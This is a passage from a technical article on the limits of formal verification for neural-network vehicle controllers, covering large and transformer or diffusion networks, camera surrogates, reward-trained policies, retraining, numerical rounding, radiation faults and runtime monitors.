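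Retraining the network can make the measured limits obsolete even if the vehicle stays the same. If the new network flies the drone faster and accelerates it harder, the model may be less accurate. The team has to fly the new network cautiously at first and measure the errors again before relying on the old limits.

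## Where the guarantees do not reach current deep-learning practice

Retraining is one of several ways a learned controller can violate the assumptions behind its proof. Most controllers that researchers have certified are small feedforward networks with fixed weights, and the proofs usually assume that these networks receive the vehicle's true state and compute with exact arithmetic. Many current controllers violate at least one of these assumptions.

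### Larger networks and other kinds of network

Verifiers can handle very large networks when the vehicle's dynamics are not involved. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a yearly contest between verification programs. The largest network in the contest is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. A typical task for such a network is to check whether its label stays the same when the pixels change slightly, which concerns a single evaluation of the network. The contest's benchmark on the Lyapunov stability of a controller uses 275 parameters. Its designers also replaced the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small ReLU network, so a proof applies only to that approximation.

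Verifying the closed loop is harder because the program has to follow the network and the vehicle through many steps. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett write in *Closing the Loop* (2026) that the best tools do not yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous systems. Their program, CLIPPER, proved six of the eight true requirements in a standard set of problems. Neither CLIPPER nor the five tools they compared it with could prove the requirement for a quadrotor with 12 state variables or for a docking spacecraft. CORA did prove the quadrotor requirement in the 2026 competition, but the results don't conflict because Akinwande and colleagues used a discrete-time version of the equations.

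The mismatch in size is smaller for flight control than for robotics. The flight control networks of Holt and colleagues have about 2,500 parameters, and the earlier guidance networks they list have up to 120,000. In robotics, Schoellig and colleagues describe vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements and easily reach billions of parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters would be about a million times the size of the networks of Holt and colleagues.

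These models are transformers, which are also harder to verify than other networks of the same size. The verification contest includes two image-classifying transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers gave them only two or three layers because ordinary transformers would have been too difficult to verify. The two networks classify only about 60% of images correctly.

Most of the proofs assume that the command is a function of the state, u = N(x), and this does not hold for diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a command, so the same state can produce different commands. This is useful when there are several good commands. For example, a drone heading straight for a pole can pass it on the left or the right. A network trained by regression on examples of both may output their average and hit the pole, whereas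 a diffusion model can output one or the other.

If the random part of the command is small, an analyst can treat it as a disturbance. For example, the one-neuron vehicle still settles within a tilt of 0.32 when its command varies randomly by up to 0.3. Treating the randomness as a disturbance doesn't work for the pole, where the two good commands are nearly opposite. The engineer could instead fix the random numbers in advance, which turns the model into an ordinary function, but the verifier then has to follow every refinement step.

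A more practical approach is to have a large model plan the path and a small certified network fly it. A contraction proof can cover every path within stated limits, but it doesn't show that the large model's path is sensible.

### Cameras and estimated states

Many controllers receive camera images instead of the state. If the camera is a function P of the state x and of conditions ξ such as lighting, the closed loop is

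x_next = f(x, N(P(x, ξ)))

To analyse this loop, a program has to calculate every image the camera could produce from a set of states, but nobody has a formula for a real camera. Researchers replace the camera with a surrogate, usually a second network that generates the image for a given state. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that the surrogate's images don't have to match the camera's pixel by pixel, as long as the controller responds to them the same way.

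One standard problem is steering an aircraft as it taxis along a runway at 5 m/s. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from 8 × 16 pixel images taken by a camera on the wing, and a simple formula converts these estimates into a steering command. Researchers have verified this system with a surrogate in place of the camera, but the state has only two variables.

The strongest recent result is for a car that must brake to avoid an obstacle. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Using a surrogate that generates 32 × 32-pixel greyscale images, they proved that the car stops in time from 6,536 cells and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method left 38% of the cells undecided.

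The failures are weak evidence against the controller. With the published braking constants, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs at least 57 m to stop, and no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of the starting range. The share of cells that fail is only slightly higher.

How well the proof applies to a real car depends on how closely the surrogate matches the camera it replaces. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical images, the greyscale surrogate scored 0.449 on images not used in training. The researchers also built a surrogate for colour images, which scored 0.823. Apart from the state, its only variable inputs are physical quantities with stated ranges, so a proof covers a definite range of conditions. With this surrogate they decided over 80% of the cells, and nearly all of the rest had not yet been analysed. The images come from a driving simulator, and the researchers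 acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects either surrogate to the camera.

They also had to simplify the network that estimates the distance. The original, with 1.73 million parameters and transformer-style attention layers, had an average error of 0.17 m. The simpler network, which they used for the colour result, had an error of 0.38 m. In ten hours on a graphics processor, the program verified 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original. An engineer may therefore have to choose between a more accurate network and one that is easier to verify.

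Another approach leaves the images out of the proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes perception contracts, which give a set of possible estimates for each state. The analyst proves that the vehicle is safe for every estimate in the set, then has to show that the camera and its network always produce an estimate in that set.

Suppose the one-neuron controller acts on an estimate of the tilt. If the error in the estimate never exceeds 0.52, the vehicle stays within a tilt of 1.5, because at that tilt the estimate is still at least 0.98, which produces a strong enough command. If low sun raises the error to 0.6, the proof no longer applies, and the vehicle can tip over.

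The evidence for the contract is the weak point. Researchers have built contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing, but a limit based on samples can miss rare conditions. *ScenicProver* (2025) simply assumes the sensor contracts for its drone, in place of specifications that a manufacturer might provide. These contracts hold only with adequate satellite reception or low wind, depending on the sensor. Engineers can still use the proof to determine what accuracy to demand and in which conditions.

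*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) addresses this weakness by adding a check in the environment where the system will operate. Its model gives ranges for the probabilities of moving between states, and data from that environment can show whether the model still fits. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) instead calculates bounds on every image a camera could capture from a set of positions in a reconstructed 3D scene. These bounds are rigorous only for the reconstruction, so someone still has to show that it matches the real scene.

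An analysis that leaves out perception and assumes the controller receives the aircraft's true state can hide a considerable loss of accuracy. *FalconWing* (2025) describes a small fixed-wing aircraft that lands using a camera. In ten simulated landings, it touched down an average of 0.37 m from the centreline, compared with 0.15 m for a controller that was given the true state.

### What training by reward leaves open

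Schoellig and colleagues compare the main ways of learning a controller, including how errors are described in each and what guarantee can follow. The table gives a selection.

| Method | Description of the error | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fit coefficients of a model with known structure | Limits on the coefficients | Stability and safety limits that hold despite the error |
| Fit a neural network model of the vehicle | Limits based on how fast the network's output can change | Stability |
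| Fit a Gaussian process, a model that reports its own uncertainty | Probable range of the motion | Safety with a stated probability |
| Imitate an expert controller | Difference from the expert's command | Safety limits, if the design leaves a margin for the difference |
| Tune a conventional controller by experiment | Uncertainty about its performance | Properties of the conventional controller |
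| Reinforcement learning with a learned model | Uncertainty of the model | Safety, with a Lyapunov function, barrier or filter |
| Reinforcement learning without a model | None | None intrinsic |

The guarantees generally depend on a stated limit on the error. Model-free reinforcement learning provides no such limit, so any guarantee has to come from analyzing the network after training. The network is then a fixed function, and an analyst can apply the same tools to it as to a cloned network, but nothing in the training makes a proof likely to succeed.

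The training algorithm maximises the average total reward, which can lead it to select a dangerous controller. If one controller always scores 100, and another scores 101 but crashes in one flight out of 200 and then scores zero, the second averages about 100.5, so training would select the second. A larger penalty for crashing would reverse that result, but it would not prove that the controller never crashes. Most algorithms also discount later rewards. With a typical factor of 0.99 per command and 100 commands per second, a reward ten seconds ahead counts for about 0.00004 of its value.

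Engineers use the name domain randomisation for training across varied simulators, as the Delft team did for its racing drones. It makes the network less dependent on any one model. Let q stand for the simulator's settings and J(q) for the score the network achieves with them. Training raises

the average of J(q) over random settings q

but a guarantee would need a limit on

the lowest J(q) for any q in the range

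The conditions a network trains on in simulation can differ greatly from those it meets on the real vehicle. Suppose the simulator varies ten properties independently and uniformly. The chance that all ten fall in the worst tenth of their ranges is one in ten billion, so the network will almost certainly never train on that combination. The real vehicle may also have a property that the simulator doesn't vary at all.

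In the one-neuron example, suppose the motor's strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 80% and 120%, and the vehicle starts at a tilt of 1.5. The original controller fails when the strength is below 83%, so it succeeds in about 93% of cases. Training might produce a steeper response, such as u = −2 tanh(1.5x), with which the vehicle recovers at every strength in the range. But the steeper controller tolerates a delay of only 0.44, down from 0.60. If the simulator has no delay, this loss does not affect the training score. Schoellig and colleagues note that it is difficult to predict how much performance is given up for robustness.

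The best partial solution is to analyse the network after training. The engineer can use the ranges of properties randomised in training to define a family of models, then try to prove stability for all of them with quadratic constraints. If that fails, a quicker check is to calculate the eigenvalues for every combination of the properties' minimum and maximum values. Ten properties give only 1,024 combinations. Passing this check is evidence of stability but not proof, because values between the extremes could still be worse.

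### Retraining and learning in flight

The trouble retraining causes depends largely on how long it takes to repeat the proof. The eigenvalue test takes little computation for small networks, and computing the Taylor maps typically took minutes. The table gives times for more demanding methods.

| Proof | Problem | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sets with CLIPPER | Adaptive cruise control, 6 state variables | 0.5 s |
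| Reachable sets with CLIPPER | Attitude control, 6 state variables | 3.5 s |
| Reachable sets with CLIPPER | Two navigation tasks, 4 state variables | 106 s and 865 s |
| Control Lyapunov function | Planar quadrotor, 6 state variables | 5 to 8 minutes on a graphics processor, 1 to 2 hours on an ordinary one |
| Reachable sets with a surrogate camera | Emergency braking, greyscale | 1,043 hours on a graphics processor |

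A team could repeat most of these proofs after every training run, but the braking proof would take 43 days on one graphics processor. Better software can greatly reduce these times. On a simple vehicle model, Akinwande and colleagues needed 79 seconds with CLIPPER, while an older program needed four and a half hours.

The new proof may also fail, even if the new controller is better. Before searching for another Lyapunov function, the team should check whether the old one, V = x²/2, still works. The original one-neuron controller reduces every tilt between 0.2 and 1.5 at a rate of at least 0.19. Any retrained controller whose command differs from the original's by less than 0.19 in this range therefore also brings the tilt down to 0.2. The allowed difference shrinks closer to zero, so the team has to check the new network's slope there.

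Some proofs still hold after the network is retrained. The quadrotor result in the table, from *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, uses a control Lyapunov function V. At every state in the region, some permitted command makes V fall. If a filter always enforces such a command, the network behind it can be retrained without invalidating the proof. Proofs also survive retraining if they rely on a monitor that makes no assumptions about the network, or on a training method that guarantees stability for every choice of weights.

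Controllers that learn in flight are harder to verify. If a controller updates its weights every second, even a five-minute proof is far too slow. The vehicle could keep flying with the old weights until the new ones are verified, but this limits how quickly it can adapt. Proving each version stable separately isn't always enough, because switching between two stable controllers can make a vehicle unstable. The same Lyapunov function has to decrease under both controllers. Schoellig and colleagues list continual learning with preserved guarantees as an open problem.

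For many flights, it would be simpler to keep the weights fixed and let the network adapt through an extra input, such as the estimated model error that the Delft drones used. The analyst can then try to prove the result for every value of that input within a stated range.

### Rounding, compression and radiation

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a flight computer rounds every result. The rounding error is usually tiny, but it can decide borderline cases. Ladner and colleagues changed their contest's rules for this reason. The old rules allowed small violations of a problem's limits, so one program could prove a claim while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Under the new rules, a counterexample has to satisfy the input limits exactly, and the organisers evaluate it with one fixed software version. They acknowledge that this makes the results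 reproducible but does not settle borderline cases for other software.

A flight controller shouldn't depend on borderline cases. The one-neuron vehicle resists gusts of up to 0.31 at a tilt of 1.5, so an ordinary rounding error of about 0.0000001 doesn't matter there. But if engineers compress the controller so that its command changes only in steps of 1/64, the command is zero for tilts below about 0.004, and the tilt grows. The vehicle never settles at zero tilt, so a claim of asymptotic stability would be false, though the error is probably harmless. The analyst can avoid most of this problem by analysing the compressed network itself and treating the remaining rounding as a disturbance.

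The verifier can contain errors too. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. An AI coding assistant did most of the work on the second-place program over two months. An aviation authority would probably want strong evidence that such a program never accepts a false proof.

Radiation can change a weight after the proof is finished. Computers commonly store the one-neuron controller's output weight of −2 as 32 bits. If radiation flips the first bit, the weight becomes +2 and the controller pushes the vehicle over. If it flips the second bit instead, the weight becomes zero and the controller does nothing. The usual protection is error-correcting memory or several copies of the weights. This is easy for a 10-kilobyte guidance network but takes much more extra memory for a model with billions of parameters.

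*Memristor-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Applications* examines memristors, which store each network weight as an electrical resistance and do the multiplication in the same place. This design saves energy and can resist radiation, but the stored values are noisy, drift over time and sometimes get stuck. In simulations of a guidance network for an interplanetary transfer, the average error on test data was about 0.01 at best, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 for ordinary digital versions. Reaching 0.01 required evaluating each layer 64 times and averaging the results, which reduces independent random noise by a factor of eight.

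Faults had a much larger effect:

| Activation function | 10% of devices stuck | 10% stuck, then retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.14 | 0.87 |
| Softplus | 0.34 | 0.086 |

If this error is one minus the cosine of the angle between the commanded and optimal thrust, as in the time-optimal training of Holt and colleagues, random steering would have an average error of 1, and the sine network with faults would be slightly worse than that. But without faults the sine network was the more accurate of the two, so test accuracy was again a poor guide to robustness.

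The study links this fragility to how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its input. Lowering the frequency of the sine functions reduced the largest measured sensitivity from 1,548 to 3. The least sensitive network resisted drift much better but was less accurate before any drift. These sensitivities were measured on sampled inputs, so they are not proven upper bounds. The results also come from simulation, and real devices could behave better or worse.

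An analyst could include drift in a proof by giving every weight a range instead of a single value. This would probably work only for small errors, because the verifier has to allow for the worst combination of values across thousands of weights. A stuck device can change a weight completely, so detecting and replacing the device seems more promising than proving that the controller tolerates it.

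### Structure in training or protection around the network

Schoellig and colleagues favour bringing more control theory into training, so that stability and safety limits shape what the network learns, much as other constraints keep ordinary networks from fitting noise. In one of their examples, a network learned to balance a pole on a moving cart while a barrier filter kept the cart within its limits during training. The filtered network also needed fewer trials to learn the task. Researchers have extended related methods from quadrotors to humanoid robots.

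These methods don't all give the same assurance. For the humanoids, a Lyapunov function helped define the reward. This encourages stable movement, but a less stable network can still score higher overall if it does better on other parts of the reward. A filter or a constrained output layer enforces its condition on every command, provided the model and the state estimate are good enough. Such a condition is much easier to write for tilt or altitude than for an image.

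The alternative is to accept that nobody can prove much about a large network and to put simpler, verified protection around it, so that the network's size hardly matters. This seems to be the only workable approach at present for a model with billions of parameters. For a guidance network with 2,500 parameters and good state estimates, this approach would miss information that an eigenvalue test could easily provide.

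Protection by a runtime monitor is also subject to the perception problem, because if a drone's only sensor is a camera, its monitor also needs a neural network to process the images. An independent altimeter would make a minimum altitude much easier to enforce. But it would not help check whether a drone instructed to land beside a red car had chosen the right car, and no barrier function is available for that requirement.
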